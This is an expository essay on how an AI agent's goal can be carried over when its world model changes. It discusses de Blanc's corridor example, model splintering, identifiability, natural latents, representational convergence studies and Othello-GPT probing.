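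### The value of the middle place

De Blanc's goal avoids this compromise because it concerns an end of the corridor. Suppose the goal had been to stand in the second place. The old values are then 0, 1, 0, 0. De Blanc doesn't work this case, but multiplying the old values by his published φ gives the new ones:

0, 1, 0.503, 0, 0.

So the middle place of the new corridor is worth 0.503, about half as much as the second place. The programmers never chose a value for a middle place because their corridor didn't have one, and the agent's observations show only that the place exists.

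In this corridor the number would make no difference, since the agent can always walk to place 2. But suppose the floor is slippery, and an attempt to reach place 2 succeeds only 40 per cent of the time and otherwise leaves the agent at an end. Staying in the middle is then worth 0.503 and trying for place 2 is worth 0.4, so the agent stays in the middle and never reaches place 2, even if that is the only place its owner wanted it.

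Even the value of 1 for new place 2 is questionable. In the old corridor, the second place was both one step from the left end and two steps from the right end. In the new corridor, place 2 is one step from the left end and place 3 is two steps from the right end. An owner who had put a lamp one step from the left end would want the agent in place 2, while an owner who had put it two steps from the right end would want the agent in place 3. Neither would want the mixture that φ produces.

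De Blanc notices a mild form of this in his own goal. He says, admitting that it stretches plausibility a bit, that the agent might stop one step short of the right end because the corridor is longer than it expected. His method leaves out that reading because the sensors tie the new right end to the old one. But a goal of seeing the right end, defined in terms of the sensors, would have worked just as well in this corridor, so the goal for which the method gives a clean answer hardly needed translating.

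The probabilities in φ also don't measure uncertainty about a fact, though they are easy to read that way. For example, φ includes a value of 0.503 for matching the middle place to the second place, but no observation in the corridor would help the agent decide whether the two are "really" the same. De Blanc's composite utility is a probabilistic mix of such possible matches. Arbital advises against letting an agent maximise a mix like this as if one of the matches were true, and prefers that the agent ask its programmers.

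### The limits of matching by structure

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It applies only to finite state models, and he says it isn't computationally tractable for large ones. A model with 30 yes-or-no features has about a billion states, so a φ between two such models has about 10¹⁸ entries. A model whose latent state is a few hundred continuous numbers has infinitely many states, so the method doesn't apply to it. De Blanc leaves continuous models to others, along with models whose time steps differ and agents that receive new sensors or motors.

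He also expected programmers to use the method in advance, by specifying a family of possible ontologies and translating the goal into each one before switching the agent on. This would give the agent a complete utility function from the start, but only if the family includes the ontology the agent ends up with. AIXI-atomic failed because it had no hypothesis that matched the ontology it needed.

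Matching by structure has another limit because labels don't matter. Suppose an old model has two sealed boxes, one holding a diamond and the other a piece of glass, which look the same and respond in the same way to everything the agent can do. Swapping the two boxes in φ, and correspondingly in φ⁻¹, leaves every term of de Blanc's formula unchanged. The fit therefore doesn't determine which box in the new model holds the diamond, although U assigns the two very different values. Wherever a goal depends on a distinction that doesn't affect the agent's predictions, matching by structure will be no better than a guess.

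De Blanc took the idea of mutual simulation from bisimulation, a computer science concept. Two systems are bisimilar if each can match every move of the other, step by step. A closely related idea in reinforcement learning is the homomorphism between Markov decision processes (MDPs), the standard mathematical models of an agent that chooses actions in sequence. It maps the states of one MDP onto those of another, usually smaller, MDP while exactly preserving the transitions and rewards.

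The corridor doesn't allow an exact map of this kind. New place 1 would have to map to old place 1, because that is the only old place where the agent sees the left end. Since stepping right must also match in both corridors, new places 2, 3 and 4 would have to map to old places 2, 3 and 4. But the agent sees the right end in old place 4 and neither end in new place 4. De Blanc's softer criterion can handle such mismatches, but it produces values like 0.503.

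Exact maps exist when the new model only adds detail. If the agent discovers that each place has a coloured floor tile, a map that drops the colours preserves everything the old model could predict, so the old values carry over without averaging. (A full MDP homomorphism must also preserve rewards, but that requirement can't be used here because the new model's rewards are what the designers are trying to find.) But dropping the colours is right only if the owner doesn't care about them, and the owner couldn't have expressed that in the old goal because the old model had no colours.

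### Carbon isotopes and chimpanzees

The diamond agent would face the same question once it learned about neutrons. Most carbon nuclei have six protons and six neutrons. Carbon-14 has eight neutrons, so it is a little heavier, but it forms the same chemical bonds. Arbital raises the question of whether it should count as carbon when the agent adds up its diamonds. It would count under a map that ignores neutrons, but not under one that requires nuclei like the familiar ones.

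The second most common kind of carbon is carbon-13, not carbon-14 as LessWrong's tutorial says. Carbon-13 makes up about 1.1 per cent of natural carbon, which makes the problem in the tutorial's example more serious. Suppose the agent counts an atom as diamond only if it is carbon-12 and bound to four other carbon-12 atoms. In an ordinary diamond, the probability that all five atoms are carbon-12 is 0.989⁵, or about 95 per cent. The agent would therefore reject about one atom in twenty in a perfectly good diamond, and it might spend a great deal of effort sorting isotopes. A jeweller would think this absurd, but someone making diamonds for a physics experiment might not, since isotopes can matter there.

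The agent already knows how the carbon isotopes differ. The remaining question is whether the difference matters to the people who wanted diamonds, and studying carbon further would not answer it.

Arbital adds a case that seems harder than carbon. Someone who has only ever met people and rocks can easily apply the category "person". Then they learn that minds have parts, and that chimpanzees have some of these parts. Chimpanzees have smaller frontal cortices than people. They can plan and may feel empathy, but they don't have recursive language. Even if everyone agrees on these facts, a designer who rewrites "person" in terms of brain regions and abilities will produce a definition that either includes chimpanzees or excludes them, whether or not the designer thought about chimpanzees when writing it.

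An automatic method for rebinding makes many such decisions at once. Arbital suggests separating the formal part of the problem from the part that depends on values. The formal part is how an agent would transfer its goal from atoms to nuclei if carbon-12 were the only isotope. An answer would cover the typical cases, and the agent could then flag the others for people to decide. This division seems sensible, but it depends on recognising the borderline cases. Most entries in De Blanc's φ are close to 0 or 1, so the column with entries near one half would be easy to flag. If a method gave a definite answer for carbon-13, the agent would have no such sign that people should decide the case.

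### Different kinds of change

Pärnpuu's distinction between changes in the level of detail and changes in context is useful because some changes of model leave far more to decide about the goal than others. In the simplest changes of detail, a bridge law connects the old category to the new one. For example, heat corresponds to the motion of molecules, so an agent with a goal about heat could use this law to translate it. The change from atoms to nuclei is mostly of this kind, apart from isotopes.

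The translation is harder when one category corresponds to many different lower-level states, which philosophers call multiple realizability. Two people who burn their hands are both in pain, though their brain activity differs, and a chimpanzee's differs even more. An agent whose goal is to relieve pain has to group these states together. Pärnpuu suggests that behaviour and injuries could provide clues, but warns that psychologists and philosophers have long rejected behaviour as a full account of pain.

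He puts incommensurable theories at the difficult end. Following the philosopher Paul Feyerabend, he argues that mass in Newton's physics and mass in Einstein's share a name but have no logical relation, so neither can be derived from the other. An agent would then need to understand the theories, because bridge laws and more data would not be enough. That may be too pessimistic for goals about everyday objects. Newton's and Einstein's theories give nearly the same prediction of where a slow-moving diamond will be tomorrow, and a goal about diamonds needs little more than that prediction.

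To illustrate a change of context, Pärnpuu alters de Blanc's corridor into a grid of four rows with four squares each, in which the agent can still move only left and right. "Right end" still makes sense, because every row ends at the same column. Then he adds a fifth square to the top row and puts the agent in the second row. The agent now can't reach the rightmost square, and it isn't clear whether the goal refers to that square or to the end of the agent's own row.

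In such cases, Pärnpuu writes, an agent can either ignore the added context or redefine its goal to include it. An agent that drives people to work to help the local economy should keep doing so after it learns how large the universe is. When a language program that has processed only letters discovers punctuation, it should redefine its goal to include it. To choose between the responses, he suggests running simulations with the old and new models and keeping the one that achieves the goal better. As he partly acknowledges, this helps only if the measure of success still applies after the change. It does for the language program, because people can compare its text with human text under either model, but for the agent in the grid it is unclear whether the measure still applies.

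His last kind involves social categories. A medical agent that defines humans purely by their biology might treat a patient with extensive implants badly. People's own use of the word "human" is changing, so an agent could follow the change by observing how they speak and act. But Pärnpuu points out that an agent observing a slave-owning society would have concluded that slaves were not full persons.

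He admits that most real cases mix several kinds, so the division is more useful for judging how hard a change will be than for assigning each change its own method.

### Model splintering

Armstrong later named the general phenomenon "model splintering". In his slides *"Generalised" models*, he lists successive theories of physics, from Aristotle's elements and celestial spheres through Newton and relativity to quantum theory, each with different basic objects. Next to them he puts moral ideas from different periods: that honour is vital, that women should be protected, that happiness is important. "Honour" once seemed to name one thing, but it now covers reputation, integrity, courage and several other qualities that don't always go together.

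*Technical model refinement formalism* describes a model as a set of features F, a set of environments E, and a probability distribution Q. For a gas, the features might be pressure, volume and temperature, and Q would express the gas laws that connect them. A better model may add features, such as the size of the molecules, and then what used to be a single case becomes several.

Adding features to a model harms a goal only when the goal has several reasonable versions in the new model and those versions require different actions. Consider a sorting machine that has seen only two kinds of object, red cubes that are smooth and dark, and blue eggs that are furry, glow, and contain vanadium. Its goal is to collect the red ones. In the objects it has seen, "red", "smooth" and "cube" always go together, so the goal might equally well concern colour, texture or shape. Armstrong's slides include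 a red, dark, furry egg that contains vanadium. The machine should collect this egg if the goal is about colour, but not if it is about texture or shape.

The goal of standing in the second place splinters in the same way when the corridor grows, because "one step from the left end" and "two steps from the right end" no longer describe the same place. De Blanc's method combines the possibilities into one set of values. An agent built around splintering would compare the versions and could act cautiously or ask for help where they disagree. This seems better because it keeps the disagreement visible. However, it doesn't determine which version is right, and it requires some way to list the reasonable versions. It is always possible to construct more versions, such as "red, except for this particular egg", and only a preference for simple or natural definitions excludes them.

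### Ontological crises in humans

People have learned that atoms have parts, and most still know what they mean by a diamond. Explaining how they manage this might help designers of AI agents, but Wei Dai (2012), in *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, doubts that people have managed it in any way that would help.

Dai imagines a robot that collects spare change around the house. Its world model and utility function are both defined in terms of everyday objects with shapes and colours. A prankster replaces the world model with one based on particle physics. The utility function no longer receives the kind of input it was written for, and the program crashes.

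Dai says human models also treat large things as basic, dividing the world into the self, other people, and various kinds of dumb matter. In such a model, pain is something like a label attached to a person, although physics has no such label. When people learn physics, they keep this model and their old values rather than rebuilding the model from particles or translating their values into particle terms. They use physics only where it improves a prediction. Dai thinks this is rather clever, because nobody has to decide which movements of particles constitute pain. But he doubts it would still work if people had many copies of themselves running on different hardware, or merged into group minds without clear boundaries.

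LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *Ontological crisis* gives loss of faith in God as a clear human example. Dai thinks it is a weak one, because the believer's world of gods, people and matter changes only in that the number of gods becomes zero, and goals about people and matter still refer to something. A commenter on Dai's post replied that learning something never existed is harder than learning it has parts. A diamond made of quarks still exists to be valued, unlike a god who never existed. Both points seem right. The believer's model changes very little, but a believer whose main goal was to please God has nothing in the new model to transfer that goal to.

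Other commenters denied that there was any crisis. One wrote that learning that apples are made of atoms doesn't make them hard to eat. When another asked for a serious practical problem, someone suggested the question of when fetuses and animals can feel pain that matters morally. These are borderline cases like the chimpanzee, and people do disagree about them. *Ontological Crises (2018)*, a post on the blog Bayesian Investor, makes the related complaint that writers usually choose examples where what people would want is fairly obvious. So people's success with diamonds and apples may be weak evidence of how they would handle difficult cases.

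Dai also suggests that there may be no acceptable translation. People dislike arbitrary moral rules, and evolution didn't shape their world models to be translatable, so every available scheme might look arbitrary. A commenter replied that the requirements allow too many translations rather than none. The corridor example supports the commenter, since it allows at least two sensible readings of "second place". It also partly supports Dai, because nothing in the example makes one reading less arbitrary than the other.

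### Candidate formulas for rebinding

The human behaviour Dai describes resembles the use of what LessWrong's tutorial calls a multi-level map. An engineer thinks about wings when designing an aircraft and about atoms when doing chemistry, and keeps the levels connected. An agent with such a map could define its goal at the upper level, in terms of "that sparkly hard stuff", and care about whatever that stuff turns out to be at the lower level. New physics would then change the lower level while the goal stayed attached to the upper one. The tutorial says that nobody had yet proposed a formal way to do probability theory with such maps. The approach also assumes that the upper level stays fixed, but a learned model may reorganise that level too.

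De Blanc's formula could already translate a goal from one finite model to another when Arbital said of rebinding in general that "we don't yet have any candidate formulas for utility rebinding, period". Taken literally, Arbital's claim was therefore wrong. It is fairer as a claim about agents that can adopt any computable model, because de Blanc's formula doesn't apply to them.

Armstrong's work on splintering offers another candidate, or at least a condition that candidates should meet. Let q be a map that takes each situation in the new model to the old situation it refines, wherever there is one. An acceptable new utility function U* must then satisfy

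U*(e) = U(q(e)) for every new situation e that q covers.

The agent should prefer the simple functions among those that meet the condition, and it should treat the goal as splintered if the simple ones disagree. This is more general than de Blanc's method because it doesn't need a finite list of states. But q plays the same role as φ, and the condition assumes q is given, while the designers don't have it for a learned model. Research on "natural latents", hidden variables that different models ought to share, studies when such a map should exist.

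Arbital itself sketches a way to do without q. The designers would restrict the agent to hypotheses in a causal language that they can read and that can express any computable pattern of sense data. They would then write a program that searches the model for things matching a description. For carbon, it would look for things made of three kinds of part, six of each. For diamond, it would look for such things, each bound to four others in a tetrahedral pattern. The designers wouldn't have to tell the program where the model represents the category of diamond, and they could rerun the search after every update.

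This plan is better than AIXI-atomic's fixed count because the description can match a model nobody anticipated. But it still depends on the agent expressing the world's structure directly in the designers' language. Any language flexible enough to express every pattern can also describe a computer that simulates something else. Arbital concedes that the agent's best hypothesis might be a description of a computer simulating the world. The search would then find no diamonds, even if the model predicted the behaviour of real diamonds perfectly.

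## Does accurate prediction lead a model to human categories?

Every method for rebinding a goal assumes that the new model contains something corresponding to the old category. If learning to predict well also led a model to human categories, designers could count on finding that counterpart. Results in statistics and philosophy give good reasons to doubt that it does, while a theorem and a series of measurements suggest that it does. These results conflict less than they seem to, because some concern whether a correct translation map φ exists and others concern whether anyone could find it from the data.

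### Two models with the same predictions

A statistical model is identifiable if no two settings of its parameters give the same predictions. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, write this as

if P_θ₁(x) = P_θ₂(x) for every observation x, then θ₁ = θ₂.

They give the example of a simulated coin. A program draws a hidden number z from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports heads if z is above zero. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ, so μ = 1 with σ = 1 and μ = 10 with σ = 10 both give 84 per cent heads, and no number of flips would show which setting is right. But the difference matters to someone who wants z to stay below 5, which happens almost always under the first setting and about 31 per cent of the time under the second.

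The same thing can happen to a goal about diamonds. Suppose two hidden causes affect what a camera records: z₁, the amount of diamond on a table, and z₂, the brightness of a lamp, each measured relative to its average. The two are independent, and each follows a standard Gaussian distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. A rival model uses these causes instead:

w₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and w₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2.

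This is the same pair of axes rotated by 45 degrees. w₁ and w₂ are independent and each has variance 1, so they are also two standard Gaussian causes. If the rival model undoes the rotation when it maps causes to camera readings, it gives every reading exactly the same probability as the original model does. Hyvärinen and colleagues prove this for any number of Gaussian causes and any rotation.

Suppose the designers define U as "the first coordinate", believing that it measures diamond. In the rival model, the first coordinate is 0.71 z₁ + 0.71 z₂, an equal mixture of diamond and lamplight. If an hour's work can add either one unit of diamond or three units of light, an agent with the original model scores 1 for the diamond and 0 for the light, so it makes diamonds. An agent with the rival model scores 0.71 for the diamond and 2.12 for the light, so it turns up the lamp.

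The rival model has lost no information, since z₁ = (w₁ − w₂)/√2 recovers the amount of diamond exactly. A correct φ therefore exists, but the camera data don't favour it over a φ that uses some other angle. Because φ has only two unknown coefficients here, two latent states labelled with the true amount of diamond would normally be enough to determine it, but someone who can recognise diamonds has to supply those labels.

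### Causes that are not Gaussian

The rotation works because a cloud of Gaussian points looks the same from every angle. Suppose instead that each cause is a coin flip worth +1 or −1. Then the rotated causes depend on each other, since w₁ is zero exactly when w₂ is not, and a method that looks for independent causes would reject them. *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis for Discrete-Time and Continuous-Time Signals* (2021) states the theorem behind this, due to Darmois and Skitovich: two weighted sums of independent variables can be independent only if every variable that appears in both is Gaussian. Independent component analysis (ICA) uses this fact to separate mixed signals, such as several voices picked up by several microphones. It can recover the sources up to their order, sign and scale if the mixing is linear and at most one source is Gaussian.

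The causes of a camera image don't combine linearly. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, showed that if the mixing function can be anything, infinitely many sets of independent causes fit the same data. For example, suppose the data are people's heights and weights. A person's weight percentile among people of the same height has the same distribution at every height, so it is independent of height, and the two together determine the person's weight. Height and this percentile therefore look like two independent causes of the data. But so do weight and a person's height percentile among people of the same weight, and independence gives no reason to choose one pair over the other.

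Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved a similar result in 2019 for "disentangled" representations, in which each latent variable is supposed to track one factor of a scene, such as an object's colour or size. They showed that for any model with independent latent variables, infinitely many others fit the data equally well but mix all the factors together. They also trained more than 12,000 models and found that the random starting point and the training settings mattered more than the choice of method.

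These non-identifiability results apply when the observations are separate snapshots and no other information is available. Hyvärinen and colleagues review two remedies. One uses the order of observations in time, and the other uses an extra observed variable that shifts the distribution of the causes. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) restricts the mixing function instead. An agent observes the world as a time series and has access to its own actions, so the results are less discouraging for agents than for systems that learn from unrelated photographs.

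But the remedies recover whatever variables generated the data, assuming those variables were independent once the side information is known. The categories people care about often aren't independent. In a jeweller's shop, for example, diamonds usually lie under the brightest lamps.

### Models that keep only what the reward needs

The rotated model still contains the diamonds, but a model can also lose them altogether. In reinforcement learning, the value of a state is the total reward an agent can expect from there on. Christopher Grimm and colleagues proposed in 2020 that a model used for planning only has to get values right. They call two models value equivalent, for a given set of policies π and value functions v, if both give the same result for the one-step calculation

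(T_π v)(s) = E[r + γ v(s′)].

Here r is the reward for the next step under π, s′ is the state that follows, and γ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards. A planner that relies only on such calculations will make the same choices with either model.

MuZero, DeepMind's program for board and Atari games, is the best-known system of this kind. DeepMind trained MuZero's model to predict rewards, values and the program's own choice of moves, and did not require the latent state to contain enough information to reconstruct the board or screen. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints*, therefore places MuZero among the models that keep only the statistics relevant to reward and value.

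A shop robot might earn the same reward for handling a diamond as for handling a ruby. A value-equivalent model can then use one latent state for both. If the designers later give the robot a U that counts diamonds, no φ will be correct, because φ must return the same answer whether the state stands for a diamond or a ruby. Labelled examples can't solve this problem, although they helped with the rotated model.

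Grimm and colleagues also showed that as the set of policies and value functions grows, fewer models remain equivalent, until only a perfect description of the environment is left. An agent trained for many purposes will therefore tend to keep more distinctions. But to be sure that it distinguishes diamonds from rubies, the designers would have to make some of the training reward depend on the difference, and they would need a way to tell the two apart when giving that reward.

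Training a model by prediction alone, without any reward, may not lead it to human categories. Many such models predict their own next latent state rather than the next image. Lee, Suh and Lee (2026), in *Learning World Models through Contrastive Identification of Actions*, point out that the encoder then also produces the target of the prediction. An encoder that gave every image the same latent state would make prediction trivial, so engineers add a term that forces the latent states to vary. That term doesn't determine which differences in the world they reflect.

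Engineers sometimes also train the model to guess the agent's action from the states before and after it. Lee and colleagues show with a small example that this task can also lose information the planner needs. An agent picks a direction, left or right, and a number B from −2, −1, 1 and 2, then moves |B| steps in that direction. One encoder keeps only the direction, while another keeps the distance as well. The distance reveals the size of B but not its sign, so with either encoder, the best guess for B is 0 and the expected squared error is 2.5. Training on squared error therefore does not favor keeping the distance, although a planner needs it to tell a near goal from a far one.

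They then trained models to pick the true action from a set of plausible alternatives. Average success over five simulated control tasks was 60.8 per cent, compared with 51.5 per cent for the basic predictive model and 53.9 per cent for the version trained on squared error. The gain suggests that the basic model had left out distinctions that mattered for the tasks, or stored them in an awkward form. If a model can leave out the distance to its goal, it could easily leave out the difference between diamond and glass too.

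### Structure and reference

Philosophers have debated a more general version of this problem. Bertrand Russell argued in 1927 that physics gives us knowledge only of the world's structure, meaning how things are related and not what they are. The mathematician Max Newman replied in 1928 that such knowledge would be almost empty, because any collection with enough members can have any structure.

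If a map shows three stations in a row, we can give three teacups in a cupboard the same structure by naming them after the stations and counting two cups as related whenever the map puts their stations side by side. The claim that some relation among the cups matches the map is then true, but we learn from it only that there are at least three cups. Similarly, we learn little from the claim that some pattern in a network's latent states has the structure of facts about diamonds, unless we limit which patterns count.

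In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Hilary Putnam argues that even a complete list of the true sentences would not settle what a word like "cat" refers to. His permutation argument starts with any shuffling π of the objects in the world. If every name that referred to an object a now refers to π(a), and every predicate that held of a now holds of π(a), then every sentence keeps its truth value. For example, if π swaps cats with cherries and mats with trees, "a cat is on a mat" becomes a claim about cherries and trees, but it is true in the same circumstances as before because "on" is reinterpreted to match. The sealed boxes that de Blanc's method could not tell apart are a small example of the same problem.

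One reply to Putnam is that "cat" refers to cats because cats cause us to use the word. He answered that the shuffle would reinterpret the word "cause" too. His answer is much less convincing for a machine, because light from the table reaches the camera whether or not any theory describes it. This physical connection rules out the teacups. It doesn't rule out the 45-degree rotation, because light from the table and the lamp affects w₁ just as directly as it affects z₁.

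### Natural abstractions

The case for convergence on human categories starts from the fact that no predictor can track every detail, an argument Yann LeCun makes in the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026). Nobody can measure the position and speed of every molecule in a gas, but the law PV = nRT predicts its pressure using only a few quantities. LeCun says people invented the concepts of molecules, cells, organisms and societies for the same reason, since each level leaves out details that nobody could predict and so allows longer forecasts. He wants to build systems that learn to do the same.

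This explains why a machine would form abstractions of some sort, but it does not show that they would match ours. Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is an attempt to show that they would. It consists of three claims. The first is that the world can be summarised well, because the information about one part of it that matters far away is much smaller than a full description of that part. The second is that many different kinds of mind would learn the same summaries, and the third is that most everyday human concepts are summaries of this kind.

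*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a theorem that supports part of this. Alice and Bob each learn a model of the same environment. Their models give the same probabilities to two observables, X₁ and X₂, which might be two regions of space or the same place at two times. Alice and Bob each explain the observations with their own latent variable, and the two variables may look nothing alike. Alice wants a guarantee that her variable is a function of Bob's.

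A latent variable Λ satisfies *mediation* if X₁ and X₂ are independent once Λ is known:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).

In other words, Λ accounts for everything that the two observations have in common. It satisfies *redundancy* if either observation alone is enough to work it out:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

In the approximate version, H(Λ | X₁) and H(Λ | X₂), the uncertainties about Λ that remain after seeing one observation, must each be at most some small number of bits. A variable that satisfies both conditions is a natural latent. An example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. A small sample from anywhere in the container gives nearly the same reading, and given the temperature, the molecules in one corner carry almost no further information about those in another.

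The theorem is that any variable satisfying redundancy is a function of any variable satisfying mediation. The exact case has a short proof. If Alice's variable is redundant and Bob's mediates, then X₁ and X₂ are independent once Bob's value is fixed, and so are f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂). But f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are always equal, because both equal Alice's variable. Two independent quantities can always be equal only if both are constant. Each value of Bob's variable therefore determines the value of Alice's.

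If Alice is the designer and Bob is the agent, that function is φ for this one variable. Redundancy is also necessary for the guarantee to cover every model Bob might have. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent variable, since X₁ accounts for whatever it shares with X₂. Alice's variable must then be a function of X₁ and, by the same reasoning, of X₂.

### The loaded coin

Suppose a coin lands heads either 90 per cent or 10 per cent of the time, and Alice's latent variable is which kind of coin it is. X₁ and X₂ are two batches of flips. The flips are independent once the kind is known, so mediation holds exactly. A batch of three flips leaves an average of about 0.14 bits of uncertainty about the kind, and a batch of a thousand leaves practically none, so redundancy very nearly holds for large batches. Bob might describe the coin by its centre of gravity, or by the settings of the machine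 that made it. If his description accounts for the agreement between the batches, Alice can use it to tell which kind of coin it is.

Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails was more common, which is the median of the batch, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. Someone who knows one batch has an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of the other. The theorem's bound is twice this figure, so someone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about Carol's median.

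The median is redundant, but it is not a natural latent. Two batches that both favour heads are also likely to have similar numbers of heads, perhaps about 550 each or about 900 each, and the median doesn't account for that similarity. The bias does, but it can only be estimated from any one batch. Most natural latents of interest are approximate and have to balance the two conditions in this way.

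The theorem is consistent with the rotated model. Suppose two cameras each record enough to work out the amount of diamond and the brightness of the lamp, and w₁ and w₂ together account for everything the cameras have in common. The amount of diamond is then redundant, so the theorem guarantees that it is a function of w₁ and w₂, as it is in the rotated model. But the theorem doesn't provide the function. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that two agents who want to talk would still have to do the hard work of finding out which words refer to which natural latents.

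### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The gaps in the theory might matter less if trained networks converge in practice. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) proposes that networks with different data and training objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall; here the shadows are images and sentences. The paper argues that convergence is likely because fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve one, larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best representation, and networks tend to favour simple solutions.

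To compare two models, they look at which items each model places close together. For each item i, they list the k nearest items in model A and the k nearest in model B, and compute the overlap

s(i) = |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k.

The alignment score is the average of s(i) over all items, and it is 1 when the lists always match. To compare vision and language models, the researchers gave the images from 1,024 Wikipedia image-caption pairs to a vision model and the captions to a language model, with k = 10. Language models that were better at predicting text had higher alignment scores with the vision models. In a separate test of 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks were more similar to one another.

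The highest alignment score between vision and language was only 0.16, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether that reflects strong alignment plus noise or poor alignment. In their mathematical argument, they also assume that each kind of observation carries all the information about an event. They acknowledge that the assumption fails for real data, since no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech".

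Even with a perfect score, designers would not know where a model represents the diamonds. A rotation preserves all distances between points, so the lists of neighbours stay the same. The model with z₁ and z₂ and the one with w₁ and w₂ would therefore score exactly 1, yet the same U written on the first coordinate would make one agent produce diamonds and the other turn up the lamp.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) also questions the measurements, arguing that 1,024 pairs of images and captions are too few to test more than rough agreement. In a small collection, a photograph of a car and its caption may both have the only other car as their nearest neighbour. In a large one, the vision model finds a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make. With the number of neighbours fixed at 10, the score between one vision model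 and one language model fell from 0.135 on the original pairs to 0.008 on 15 million. Pairs of models of the same type, such as two vision models, stayed about as similar as before. The paper concludes that images and text lead to the same broad categories but to different arrangements within them.

Size can also inflate some measures of similarity. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that models with longer lists of latent numbers look more alike by chance. So do models with more layers, because researchers usually report the best match over all pairs of layers. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions and subtracting the similarity that remained. The correlation between similarity and the language models' ability then fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for centred kernel alignment, which compares all the pairwise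 similarities at once, but stayed near 0.85 for neighbour overlap. They conclude that models increasingly agree on which items are close together but not on the distances between them.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, dispute part of this. They found that the correction can remove a real trend when applied to the best match over many layers, and that a positive trend survived when they compared fixed layers. They therefore regard global convergence as an open question. They also think the change of scale explains at least part of the fall that Koepke and colleagues reported, since the ten nearest neighbours in a larger collection lie closer together. A goal about vehicles may need only broad categories, but the fall still matters for a goal that separates diamond from cubic zirconia, because that goal depends on the fine scale, where the models agree least.

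Some of the similarity may have little to do with the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models with random, untrained weights were more alike than trained ones, which suggests that much of the similarity comes from their shared architecture. Huh and colleagues mention that the results may also be biased because researchers often try to build systems that think like people. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes a version of Newman's point, arguing that similar representations are not evidence of a shared reality without a stronger test of what they represent.

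### Do the things people value meet the conditions?

The natural latents theorem applies only if the agent's latent variables account for everything the two observations share. The shop robot's model doesn't meet this condition because a latent state that covers both diamonds and rubies can't explain why two photographs of the same stone agree in colour. A model trained to predict images in detail is more likely to meet the condition than one trained only on reward.

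People and the agent must also agree on some predictions and on how to divide the world into X₁ and X₂. That seems reasonable for everyday objects, even if the agent knows far more physics, because the theorem allows them to disagree about other observations. But a natural latent doesn't exist for every pair of observations, and Wentworth and Lorell do not ask whether the things people value satisfy their conditions.

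Redundancy is the important condition for a hand-written goal, because the human variable must be redundant for every suitable model to determine it. Diamond probably meets this condition fairly well. A chip from either of two corners of a stone would alone identify it as diamond, and so would a hardness test or a measurement of how well it conducts heat.

A friend's happiness is a harder case. Suppose X₁ is the friend's face and X₂ is the friend's letters. An unhappy person who wants to spare others will smile and write cheerfully, so both observations reveal only how happy the friend appears to be. The theorem then guarantees that the agent's model contains apparent happiness, but not that it contains real happiness, which is what Wentworth's idealised person wanted. Other observations, such as sleep and private conversations, might reveal more, so whether the guarantee covers real happiness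 depends on somebody choosing the right observations.

Some things people value leave few traces. An heirloom ring matters to its owner because a grandmother wore it. A good copy would look the same in every photograph and pass every test of the metal, though a record of who owned the original might distinguish the two.

A value can satisfy redundancy very well on average and still fail in the cases that matter most. Carol's 0.058 bits come almost entirely from coins that are close to fair. The median is practically certain for a strongly biased coin, but a fair coin leaves about a full bit of uncertainty, which is no better than guessing. "Person" and "pain" may also have a few unclear cases, such as the chimpanzee, and a planner searching for high scores could well end up among them.

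## What do trained world models turn out to represent?

Much of the evidence comes from board games and simulated physics, because researchers can most easily check what a network has learned when they know the true state of its world. The set of states S is easy to write down in these settings, where a state might be the colour of every disc on a board, or the angle and speed of a pole. Experimenters can then look for those quantities in the network's latent state.

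### Othello-GPT and the colour of the discs

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move flips the opposing discs that it traps between two of the mover's own. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, only to predict a legal next move. The training data was 20 million games of random legal moves, each written as a list of squares. The network, called Othello-GPT, was given no board, rules or disc colours. Once trained, its top choice was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. Memorisation can't explain this, because a version trained without any of the games that open on square C5 did nearly as well.

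To test whether the network represented the board, Li and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that predict a property people can name from a network's internal numbers. For each square, the probe predicted black, white or empty. Linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the internal numbers, were wrong at least 20 per cent of the time, not much better than their error rate of about 27 per cent on an untrained network. Using a small two-layer network as the probe reduced the error to 1.7 per cent. The trained network seemed to represent the board, but in a form that weighted sums could not recover accurately.

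In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed the same network but labelled the discs "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. "Mine" refers to the discs of the player about to move, and "yours" to the opponent's.

| Probe | Best accuracy over the network's layers |
|---|---|
| Linear, black / white / empty | 75.0% |
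| Nonlinear, black / white / empty | 98.7% |
| Linear, mine / yours / empty | 99.6% |

The network's categories suit its task. It has to predict moves for both players, so it alternates between acting as White and acting as Black, as *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out. With "mine" and "yours" it needs only one rule for legal moves, instead of the two it would need with "black" and "white".

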